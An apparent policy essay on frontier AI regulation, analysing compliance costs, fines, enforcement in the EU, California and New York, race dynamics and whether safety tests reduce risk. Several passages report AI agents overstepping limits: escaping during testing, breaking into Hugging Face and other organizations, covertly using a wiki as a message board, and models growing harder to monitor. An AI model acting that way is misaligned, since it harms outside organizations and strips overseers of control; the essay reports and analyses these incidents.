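Evidence from other industries shows a much weaker advantage for large companies than The Future Society's percentages suggest. Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023), in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, measured how much American employers spent on staff who dealt with regulation between 2002 and 2014. They rated 19,636 job tasks by how closely each related to regulation, then combined the ratings with wage data from about 1.2 million workplaces. On average, this work took between 1.34 and 3.33 percent of a firm's wage bill, depending on how broadly they defined it. (The lower figure matches The Future Society's by coincidence.)

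Firms with about 500 employees spent the largest share of their wages on compliance. Their share was 47 percent higher than that of the smallest firms and 18 percent higher than that of the largest. Trebbi and colleagues found that exemptions for small businesses helped explain the rise from small to mid-sized firms. Large firms seemed to save money by giving the work to specialists. The study found no evidence that regulators' enforcement explained the pattern.

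An 18 percent difference is modest. If the largest firms had 50,000 employees, a hundred times as many as the mid-sized ones, and paid similar wages, their compliance staff would cost about 85 times as much. That gives an elasticity of about 0.96 with respect to the number of employees. The Future Society's elasticity with respect to training compute was 0.12.

Much ordinary regulation applies to things a company has more of as it grows, such as employees, factories and products. The duties on frontier developers apply mainly to companies and models, whose numbers need not rise with training compute. So the American data doesn't show that The Future Society's elasticity is too low, but it suggests that AI compliance costs would scale more like those of other regulation if lawmakers attached duties to things that grow with the business, such as each data center or each major use of a model.

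The study also leaves out several costs that matter for AI developers, including fees for outside lawyers and auditors, the initial cost of learning new rules, and investments that companies abandon because of regulation. Adding equipment raised the total by about 20 percent.

The revenue test in California, New York and Illinois is similar to exemptions for small businesses. Fixed costs are likely to be the greatest burden for companies just above the $500 million threshold. If compliance cost $3 million a year, it would take 0.5 percent of revenue at a company with $600 million in revenue and 0.005 percent at one with $60 billion. In the EU, a start-up with a model just above 10^25 FLOP and no revenue would have to pay all its compliance costs with investors' money.

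## Fines and enforcement

Delay and testing cost a developer money, and so can breaking the law. A company that weighs only money complies when this holds:

C < p × (F + L)

A company has a financial reason to comply with the law if complying costs less than it expects to lose by breaking it. The cost of complying includes sales lost to delay. The expected loss is the fine plus any other losses, such as customers or access to a market, multiplied by the chance that the company gets caught and pays. If the fine and other losses add up to $50 million and that chance is 10 percent, the expected loss is $5 million. The company would therefore spend $2 million to comply, but not $20 million.

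If the cost of making a model safe rises with training compute but the fine and the chance of paying it stay the same, breaking the law becomes cheaper than complying once a model is large enough.

### Fixed sums and percentages

In the EU, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The 3 percent maximum applies to providers with turnover above €500 million.

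California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The law firm O'Melveny describes the penalty as applying to large frontier developers, so a smaller company that never publishes its transparency report seems to face no fine. New York's limits are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Legislators considered much larger fines. SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, would have allowed fines of up to 10 percent of the cost of a model's training compute, and up to 30 percent for later violations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. An early draft of New York's RAISE Act used 5 and 15 percent. The version that New York's legislature passed in 2025 replaced these percentages with $10 million and $30 million, and the final amendments reduced those amounts to $1 million and $3 million.

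The table applies each rule to a developer with $60 billion in annual revenue. It uses Heim and Koessler's estimate of about $70 million for the compute in a 10^26 run, and assumes that ten times the compute costs ten times as much.

| Law or bill | Maximum fine | Model at 10^26 FLOP | Model at 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | €15 million or 3% of turnover | $1.8 billion | $1.8 billion |
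| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million | $1 million |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| RAISE as first passed | $10 million, then $30 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $10 million, then $30 million |
| Early RAISE draft | 5%, then 15% of compute cost | $3.5 million, then $10.5 million | $35 million, then $105 million |
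| SB 1047 | 10%, then 30% of compute cost | $7 million, then $21 million | $70 million, then $210 million |

Only the abandoned fines based on a percentage of compute cost would have increased with the size of the model. They would also have applied to a well-funded laboratory with no sales. If such a laboratory spent $700 million on compute for one model, SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to $70 million for a first violation. The EU's maximum fine for the same laboratory is €15 million.

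The EU's maximum fine rises with the company's revenue. A developer that also sells advertising or phones could therefore face a far larger fine than a specialist laboratory for the same failure with the same model. For a company with $60 billion in revenue, the EU's maximum is $1.8 billion, much higher than anything the American bills proposed. SB 1047's maximum of 10 percent of the cost of training compute would reach that amount only for a model trained with $18 billion worth of compute.

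A bill that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced in September 2026 would impose fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*. A violation that lasted a year could cost a company about $91 million.

### What the fines mean to a large developer

A company with $60 billion in annual revenue takes in about $164 million a day. The largest EU fine equals 11 days of its revenue, and California's $1 million fine equals about nine minutes.

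Delaying a launch doesn't stop all of a company's sales, because customers can keep using the older models. Suppose the new model would raise revenue by 10 percent, or $16 million a day. Four weeks of testing before release, roughly the EU code's 20 business days, would then cost about $460 million in sales. If the company expected to pay the full $1.8 billion whenever it was caught, the EU's fine alone would justify the wait only if the chance of being caught exceeded 26 percent. The $1 million fine would not justify it even if the company were certain to pay. (Lost profit would be smaller than lost sales, so the true break-even chance in the EU is probably lower.)

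A company could commit several violations at once, and it is unclear how courts would count them under SB 53. But it would take 460 separate violations for the fines to match the cost of the delay.

If documents and reports cost a company $2 million a year, a 0.2 percent chance of the maximum EU fine is enough to make them worthwhile. In California, three likely violations might be enough. The American fines can therefore justify the cost of reporting, but not of holding back a valuable model.

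A large fine also has more effect when the standard is vague. When the EU's code asks for "adequate" computing power for evaluations, a company with $1.8 billion at stake has reason to err on the generous side, and that reason gets stronger as its revenue grows. SB 53 mostly punishes companies for breaking promises they wrote themselves. Raising its maximum fine to $1 billion might make them keep those promises, but would also give them a strong reason to promise less.

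### Losses other than fines

The Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier raised this possibility in September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had attacked outside systems. Suppose the developer in the example earns a fifth of its revenue in the EU, or $12 billion a year. Losing that market for five months would cost it $5 billion in sales. If it expected both this loss and the maximum fine, a 7 percent chance of being caught would be enough to justify the four-week delay.

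An order to withdraw a model is the EU sanction tied most closely to the model itself, since the provider loses more money if the model earns more. But the Commission would probably use it rarely. Before issuing such an order, it normally holds a structured dialogue in which the provider can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). The American government has already used export controls, rather than a compute-threshold law, to cut off a developer's best models for nearly three weeks.

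Customers can also use contracts to press developers to follow their safety frameworks. The law firm ZwillGen, in *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025), expects frontier laws to influence contracts, investors' due diligence and customers' expectations, even for companies the laws don't cover. If a bank made a $50 million contract conditional on the developer following its safety framework, breaking the framework could cost the developer fifty times California's maximum penalty for one violation.

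OpenAI seems to have acted to protect its reputation after its models broke into Hugging Face, even though no regulator had fined it. In August 2026 the company asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against a year earlier. An expert told Fortune (2026) that the request could help OpenAI show regulators and investors that it supports safety, and could also create an obstacle for its competitors. OpenAI also began rewriting its own safety rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. But bad publicity is a less reliable incentive for work that outsiders can't see, because a company that quietly shortens an internal test may never get any.

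### Enforcement in the EU

The European Commission gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026, a year after the duties took effect. During that year, the AI Office held what the Commission calls technical compliance dialogues with providers. The Commission can now demand information, test models, order changes and impose fines.

The office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, Mätzler reports. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the questions in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a model's use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with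 copyright rules.

As Virkkunen described them, these questions concern developers' practices, not whether their safety budgets keep pace with their models. The answers could still show something about developers' safety efforts, particularly how much access they give evaluators.

A company that ignores a request for information from the Commission can expect a second request, and then a fine if it still doesn't answer. The Commission can also fine a company for a false, incomplete or misleading reply. It could therefore fine a company for hiding poor safety work sooner than for the work itself, which it would first have to judge inadequate.

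Virkkunen said the Commission had not sent the August requests to every provider because it was already in close contact with some. OpenAI and Anthropic received theirs in October. By then, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations during testing. The two companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office had found them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes Euronews' reporting.

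The Commission later asked both companies for further details on how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment and security, as Uuk reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

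The case may depend on an exemption for research. Both companies' models escaped during testing, and legal experts doubt that the AI Act applies at that stage. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment. If the legal experts are right, the EU's fines would not apply to much of what a developer does with its computing power, since Denain and Wu found that the final training of released models took less than a tenth of OpenAI's research compute spending.

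The Act requires companies to report serious incidents without undue delay, and the Commission has also had to judge whether a company did so. On September 5, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Two days later, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report, but Regnier would not say when, so the public can't check whether it was on time. Cornelißen cites a report that OpenAI's leaders had known about the incident for weeks before they confirmed it publicly.

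### Enforcement in California

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public allegation under SB 53 that a developer had broken its own framework. In February 2026, about a month after the law took effect, it accused OpenAI over the release of its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, as Nolan reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026).

OpenAI had classed the model as a "high" cybersecurity risk, the first of its models to reach that level. For models at that level, the company's framework calls for extra safeguards against deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before release.

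OpenAI replied that it had complied with SB 53. It said that the framework requires those safeguards only when a model also has long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that it had not found this ability when testing GPT-5.3-Codex. The company admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

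The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The dispute matters because it concerns how SB 53 should make developers increase their safety effort as their models become more capable. OpenAI both wrote the rule and interpreted it. Even if a court rejected its interpretation, the fine for a single violation would be at most $1 million.

The break-in at Hugging Face fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to a Politico report cited by The Next Web. California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation anyway and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission was reportedly also investigating OpenAI and other developers (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena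 amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*).

California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes an attack by hundreds of AI agents that lasted about two and a half days. It alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards from its experimental models, tested them in an environment with known flaws, missed signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack, and misled the public about how closely it supervised these tests. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Bonta also accuses the company of stonewalling the state's investigations.

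The complaint's caption cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. Those laws have no compute threshold, so the state could use them against the developer of a much smaller model that caused the same harm. They may also cost OpenAI more than SB 53 would, because the state is seeking an injunction as well as civil penalties. A court could order OpenAI to contain and monitor its experiments properly, and the cost of complying would rise with the number of experiments it ran.

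California's annual reports on safety incidents and whistleblowers, which start in 2027, should provide more information about enforcement. The state will combine and anonymize the data, so readers may learn how many incidents occurred but not whether the largest models caused them.

### Whether regulators can keep up

The EU unit that evaluates frontier models had 36 staff when its powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Pour Demain, an AI policy nonprofit, judged the AI Office's projected staff and budget inadequate. It recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

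The AI Act's fines and thresholds do not require the office to grow with its workload. Epoch AI's list had 33 models above 10^25 FLOP in mid-2025, and Kumar and Manning's central forecast is 165 by the end of 2028. If the office could thoroughly check ten models a year and chose them at random, each model's chance of being checked would fall from about 30 percent to 6 percent. A provider's revenue would have to grow fivefold for its expected fine to stay the same. Covering more models could therefore weaken every covered company's incentive to comply.

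In practice, the office would probably concentrate on the most capable models. Kumar and Manning expect 14 to 16 models a year near the frontier, so the unit's current staff comes to more than two people per model. That may be enough to read the reports and question the company, but repeating the company's tests would be harder.

The AI Office can get help from outside. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September, Cornelißen reports. The office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on others' models, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. These channels raise the chance of catching a violation without many more staff, especially at a large developer, which has more employees and customers who might notice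 one. In an open letter that Uuk describes, The Future Society and two other groups warned that the most demanding duties still depend on what providers report about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, including how much compute a developer used.

California's Department of Justice expected to need about eight staff for SB 53, an estimate that doesn't depend on the number of models. New York may be able to expand its program more easily, because it can charge the cost to the large developers it supervises. But its officials would still have to decide that larger models need more scrutiny and hire people who could provide it.

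## Whether the laws add to what developers already spend

Many developers were paying for safety work before any of these laws existed. A law's effect on safety spending therefore depends on how far its minimum exceeds what each company would have spent anyway.

### A legal minimum

In the simplest model, a developer would spend an amount P on safety without a law, and the law requires at least M. The developer spends whichever is larger:

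S = max(P, M)

The additional spending is S − P. Suppose the law requires safety work that costs $5 million a year:

| Developer | Would spend anyway | Spends under the law | Additional spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | $50 million | $50 million | $0 |
| Average | $4 million | $5 million | $1 million |
| Careless | $1 million | $5 million | $4 million |

The law adds $5 million in spending in total, most of it by the careless company. Doubling the minimum to $10 million would triple that to $15 million, and the careful company still wouldn't spend more.

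Real laws require particular tasks rather than a total amount of spending, so the model applies to each task separately. The EU's code would normally require even the careful developer in the table to start paying for outside evaluators if it had never hired any.

Under California's SB 53, large frontier developers write their own safety frameworks, so they largely set their own mandatory spending, M. A company has no legal reason to promise more than it already planned to do, so the law may add very little at first. It could add more later if a company wants to cut its spending. Suppose a company promises $10 million of testing a year and two years later would rather spend $6 million. It must either keep spending $10 million or publicly weaken its framework. If it keeps its promise, the law has added $4 million a year, even though the company's budget hasn't changed.

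Both the developer's planned spending (P) and the legal minimum (M) can also rise with training compute. Suppose a developer would spend $2 million on a model trained with 10^25 FLOP and the legal minimum is $3 million, so the law adds $1 million. Suppose also that P rises with compute at an elasticity of 0.5, and M at The Future Society's elasticity of 0.12. The law would then stop adding anything at about 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP. At 10^27 FLOP, the developer would spend $20 million anyway, and the minimum would be only about $5.2 million. A minimum that barely rises with compute can therefore lose its effect on the largest models first.

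### Competition between developers

The amount a developer already spends on safety isn't fixed if it depends on what rivals do. Alex Bores, the New York Assembly member who sponsored the RAISE Act, argued in Transformer that a company that loses customers to a faster rival will cut its own testing next time, so that six months of testing becomes three, then two, then one.

A small example shows why both companies might want a law to stop this. Suppose each of two developers can test a new model for three months or six. Each values the extra three months at $100 million, because they make a disaster less likely. But a developer that releases its model three months before its rival takes $200 million from it. The table shows a developer's gain or loss compared with both testing for three months:

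| | Rival tests for six months | Rival tests for three months |
|---|---|---|
| Developer tests for six months | +$100 million | −$100 million |
| Developer tests for three months | +$200 million | $0 |

A developer is $100 million better off testing for three months rather than six, whatever its rival does. Both therefore choose three, though each would be $100 million better off if both chose six. A law requiring six months would give them the result they prefer.

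A common minimum can raise effort even at a company that already meets it, although the simple model would predict no change there. Suppose a careful company is willing to test for two months longer than its fastest rival. If the rival tests for one month, the careful company tests for three. If a law then requires every company to test for at least three months, the rival tests for three and the careful company is willing to test for five.

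Bores compares the RAISE Act to New York's cybersecurity rules. The state imposed them on financial institutions in 2017, and in 2019 it extended data security duties to any business that handles New Yorkers' information. Wall Street didn't leave, which is decent evidence that such rules don't drive companies away, but it doesn't show how much they added to security spending. Bores writes that the rules "formalized what responsible companies already do", so any added spending probably came from companies that weren't already following such practices.

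Anthropic's recent behavior fits the race argument fairly well. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading developers to coordinate a slowdown (Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). The company filed its share prospectus the following month, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from it that Anthropic would bring in outside evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the whole industry did (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). A company caught in a race would take the cheaper precautions alone and the expensive ones only together with its rivals, but a company that wanted an excuse not to slow down would do the same.

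The laws in force offer limited relief from such a race. A common minimum helps most when it covers what companies compete on, which here is largely time. But the EU's code suggests 20 business days, far short of six months, and SB 53 sets no testing period. The version of the RAISE Act that Bores was defending went further, because it banned developers from releasing models that they found unreasonably dangerous in their own tests. His argument works better for that kind of law than for one that mainly requires disclosure.

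### How weak regulation can lower safety

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, describe a case in which a legal minimum makes a product less safe. Their model has a general-purpose developer and a specialist, such as a company that adapts the developer's model for hospitals. In the simplest version, events happen in this order:

1. The regulator sets a minimum level of safety for the developer, the specialist or both.
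2. The two companies agree on how to divide the revenue.
3. The developer builds the model and brings its safety to a level β₀, which costs β₀².
4. The specialist adapts the model and can raise its safety to β₁, which costs (β₁ − β₀)².
5. The finished product earns revenue equal to β₁, because customers pay more for a safer product.

Either company can walk away if it would lose money, and then neither earns anything. The key assumption is that the specialist can make up for safety work that the developer skips.

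If the developer and the specialist split the revenue equally, each earns half a unit of revenue per unit of safety. Without regulation, the developer maximizes its profit by setting β₀ at 0.25, because beyond that point more safety would cost it more than it earned. The specialist then adds another 0.25 for the same reason. The product ends up with a safety level of 0.5, and each company makes a profit of 0.1875.

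Now the regulator requires the specialist, but not the developer, to reach a safety level of 0.49, just below the product's current 0.5. The developer can then do no safety work, knowing that the specialist has to do it instead. Reaching 0.49 from zero costs the specialist 0.2401 and its half of the revenue is 0.245, so it still makes a tiny profit and stays in business. The developer saves the whole cost of its safety work, and safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49.

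That is a small drop, but a weaker rule can do more harm. If revenue is divided equally, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 that applies only to the specialist lowers safety, by about a quarter in the worst case. Below 0.375, the developer earns more by doing its usual share of the work.

The table compares this with rules that also cover the developer:

| Minimum for developer | Minimum for specialist | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
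|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| None | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.0049 |
| 0.30 | None | 0.55 | 0.185 | 0.2125 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Laufer and colleagues proved that, as long as both companies get a share of the revenue, some weak safety minimum imposed only on the specialist will lower safety. The proof assumes that costs rise with the square of effort, as they do here. The researchers also found the effect in simulations where companies invest in both performance and safety.

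Compute-threshold laws mostly avoid this problem because they regulate the developer. In the table, a minimum of 0.30 for the developer alone raises final safety to 0.55. Laufer and colleagues also found a slight improvement from regulating only the developer in an example with three specialists. Their result is a better argument against relying only on rules for particular uses, such as medicine or hiring. The EU regulates both uses and models.

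The key assumption also fits frontier risks poorly. A hospital software company can't make up for a developer's failure to protect its AI model from thieves, or stop a model from escaping during the developer's own tests. Frontier developers also sell many products directly to the public, with no specialist in between. The formal model also includes only one developer, so it doesn't cover races between several.

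The last row of the table supports part of Bores's case. When the law sets a high enough safety minimum for both companies, safety doubles and both earn more. Each would gain if both did more safety work, but without a law neither can count on the other to do it. Laufer and colleagues suggest this could help explain why companies sometimes ask for regulation.

A legal minimum could also backfire by leading some frontier developers to spend less on safety. If customers came to treat every compliant company as equally safe, a developer that had won sales by doing more than the law required would lose them, and might then cut back to the minimum. This is only a possibility, and it would be hard to detect without better figures on what developers spend.

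### What developers spend now

No major developer is known to publish a separate figure for its total safety spending. The closest is an Anthropic estimate, reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), that safety work used about 6 percent of the company's AI research and development compute in the week of July 13 to 20, 2026. The estimate for research led by AI systems was about 12 percent.

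Anthropic chose to track compute partly because outsiders can verify it more easily than most other research inputs. But a single week of data can't show whether safety's share of compute is rising or falling, and the figure leaves out salaries. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures using its internal data.

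Even evaluators with good access may not be able to publish what they find. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster. A detailed breakdown of research compute might well raise the same concern.

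Safety spending is also hard to define. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the company does its safety and interpretability research in-house because the work has commercial value as well as public benefit. (Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside a model.) Suppose a company spends $100 million on making its model follow instructions more reliably. This could make the model both safer and easier to sell, so the company could reasonably count all, half or none of the money as safety spending.

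### What Anthropic's prospectus discloses

Anthropic published its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on October 26. It reports $8.945 billion in compute and infrastructure expenses for the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). That total includes both research and the cost of serving customers. EconoTimes gives no separate amount for safety or regulatory compliance.

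If research took between a quarter and three quarters of the $8.945 billion total, and safety's share of research was 6 percent throughout the six months, Anthropic would have spent roughly $134 million to $402 million on compute for safety research. Even the lower figure is dozens of times The Future Society's estimate of about €1.4 million to bring a model at 10^26 FLOP into compliance. If these assumptions are anywhere near right, the legal minimum is far below what Anthropic already spends on safety in total, though the law could still make it do particular tasks it would otherwise skip.

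Investors would have little reason to ask for a separate figure for compliance costs. Costs of $10 million a year, for example, would be less than 0.1 percent of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure. The share of spending that goes to safety could matter more to investors and regulators.

Anthropic's prospectus covers risks at far greater length than the money spent on reducing them. Chakravorti (2026), a business dean at Tufts University, writes in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* that about 30 percent of the prospectus's 240,000 words cover risks to investors. Chakravorti also writes that the company's disclosures about its public benefit describe effort rather than results. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. That may be because people buying shares would rather hear about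 profits.

### Counting papers and people

Other measures use what companies already publish. Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. Finke used a language model to classify each title as safety-related or not, then estimated how the safety share had changed over time. The share was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at DeepMind and falling at Anthropic.

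Finke points out that Anthropic's safety share may have fallen because its product teams began to publish more, rather than because the company did less safety research. The count also gives a short blog post the same weight as a paper that took a year. Commenters on Finke's post raised three more problems. The count missed work that appeared only on Anthropic's separate alignment blog, so it understates the company's safety share. Developers rarely publish research that would help rivals build better models, so the count overstates safety's share at all of them. DeepMind also publishes a lot of general science, which makes its figures hard to compare with the others.

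Headcounts avoid some of these problems. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (March 2026), the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson wrote that the people working on AI safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which suggests a few hundred. She called investment in safety roles a "rounding error" next to the money going into more powerful models. Her headcount is a rough estimate, and job titles are an unreliable guide because an engineer who protects a model from thieves, for example, may not have "safety" in their title.

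Headcounts are also becoming less useful because AI systems do more of the work. According to Anthropic's prospectus, quoted in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), the company's models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research". A team of 50 people might double its research output by using twice as much compute, with no change in headcount. Measuring compute would capture the increase, but not the quality of the research.

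### What changed after the laws took effect

The laws have clearly created some new work, such as sending Model Reports to the EU's AI Office and quarterly summaries of internal risks to California. But these documents add to safety spending only if companies do more to make their models safe as a result.

It is hard to find safety work that the laws caused. The major developers were already publishing safety frameworks before SB 53. There is no well-documented case of a large developer writing its first framework, hiring an evaluation team or weakening its promises because of one of these laws, though some of this may have happened privately. Finke's count provides little evidence because it ends in 2025, before SB 53 took effect and only months after the EU's duties did.

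One Anthropic project shows how misleading the timing can be. In February 2026, a month after SB 53 took effect, the company set a goal of building a better way to attack its own safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. It already had a program that paid outsiders to look for ways around those safeguards, and the new method had to find weaknesses at least as well as the program's hundreds of participants combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company finished the work on October 6, almost three months early, after comparing its automated system with the outsiders' results.

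This safety work happened after the law took effect, but Anthropic's stated reason was that it might soon face attackers more sophisticated than it could simulate, including state-sponsored teams. Anthropic did not mention SB 53 when describing the goal. The law may still have had some influence, since a company that expects regulators to read its plans has more reason to carry them out.

Other changes in 2026 have clearer causes outside these laws. OpenAI began rewriting its safety rules after its models broke into Hugging Face, and it limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the federal government's request. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning their own safety standards body, which would have no government oversight and could start by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). No compute-threshold law requires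 them to create this body, although they may hope to influence future legal requirements.

A better test would compare companies that a law covers with similar ones that it doesn't. Suppose safety's share of research compute rose from 4 to 6 percent at companies just above SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold, and from 4 to 5.5 percent at frontier developers just below it. Most of the increase at the larger companies would probably have happened anyway, and the law might have added about half a percentage point. Researchers can't run this test yet because companies don't publish the figures. Even if they did, there may be too few companies near the threshold for a reliable result.

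### Why large developers support regulation

Large developers may support the laws because they already do most of what is required, so complying costs them little. That explanation fits SB 53 well, but it fits Anthropic's wider proposals less well. In a statement about its donation to the political group Public First Action, Anthropic said transparency alone is not enough. It wants fines for companies that break the rules, in addition to the outside testing and release blocking that Amodei proposed in June. A blocked release could cost Anthropic far more than anything in SB 53.

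Another explanation is that large developers want to restrain their rivals. Stokel-Walker (2026) observes in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that big American companies are warning about risk just as cheaper Chinese models erode their commercial advantage. Many of those models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters. Stricter rules on releasing such models would help companies that sell access to closed ones.

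But the existing American laws are a poor way to hold back these rivals, since no Chinese model on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list had estimated training compute above SB 53's threshold. Mandatory testing that can block a release could restrain rivals much more, so there is more reason to suspect self-interest behind the laws that developers are proposing than behind those already in force.

Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) lists among the company's aims that developers everywhere should follow safe practices "enforced by regulation". A company that sincerely feared a race would want this, but so would one that only wanted to slow its competitors. The technology newsletter Newcomer finds Anthropic's record of sincerity convincing because the founders started the company out of concern about safety, but adds that supporting regulation has turned out to be good business.

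Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that a leaked draft of an Anthropic bill would have overridden so much state law that passing it was not clearly better than passing nothing. He found the draft stronger than Congress's FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others. A single national rule would save a large developer money even if it set strict safety standards, so the draft doesn't establish Anthropic's motives either.

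OpenAI's record doesn't fit either explanation well. If SB 53 cost little for companies that already did what it required, OpenAI had little reason to lobby against it in 2025, unless it expected stricter laws to follow. It asked California to strengthen the law only after its own models had attacked another company.

Both explanations can be true of the same law. If Anthropic already spends more than the minimum and a rival spends less, the law costs Anthropic almost nothing and makes the rival spend more. Anthropic's own spending rises only if it responds to the weaker competition by testing its models for longer.

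## Whether compliance work reduces risk

Extra safety spending required by law may not reduce risk. A test lowers risk only if it finds a danger, the company changes what it does in response, and the change works.

### From a test to a lower risk

The steps multiply, so one weak step can waste good work on the others:

R = E × f × c × w

R is the expected harm that a test prevents, and E is the expected harm from a danger if nobody tests for it. The test finds the danger with probability f, the company acts on the finding with probability c, and its action prevents a share w of the harm.

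If a model has a 5 percent chance of enabling cyberattacks that would cause $20 billion in damage, the expected damage, E, is $1 billion. Suppose a test would find the danger 80 percent of the time, the company acts on half of such findings, and its safeguards then stop half of the harm. The expected reduction in damage, R, is $200 million. A perfect test would raise R to $250 million, while acting on every finding would raise it to $400 million with no extra spending on tests.

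A developer could therefore keep spending more on testing as its models grow and get little for the money. The formula also leaves out any harm that a test causes, which is no longer a theoretical concern.

### Where a required evaluation can fail

The EU code's required test for cyberattack risk can miss a danger if testers don't bring out the model's full abilities, or if they look only for dangers they already know about. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve companies' frameworks with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most of the companies scored near zero on plans to look for unknown risks. The code's requirement for open-ended testing could help companies find such risks.

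If the test does find the danger, somebody has to delay the release or pay for safeguards, and it often isn't clear who. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades developers on safety, found no procedure at xAI that connects crossing a danger threshold to the decision to release a model. It urged OpenAI to stop its leaders from overriding the company's Safety Advisory Group. It could not determine which internal body at Google DeepMind can halt a release without the executives' agreement.

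The safeguard may also address the wrong threat. A filter that refuses customers' hacking requests gives no protection if a thief copies the model, or if the company's own staff run it with the filter off. Stelling and colleagues found that, for the risk of losing control of a model, companies mostly describe research they hope to do. When a company has no working fix, a test result can lower risk only if it leads the company to hold the model back. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, according to the Future of Life Institute.

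### Where a required report can fail

An incident report required by California's SB 53 can reduce risk only if five steps succeed. The developer must notice the incident, the incident must fit the legal definition, the report must contain enough information to be useful, officials must be able to act on it, and their actions must work. If each step succeeded 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, all five would succeed about 33 percent of the time (0.8^5).

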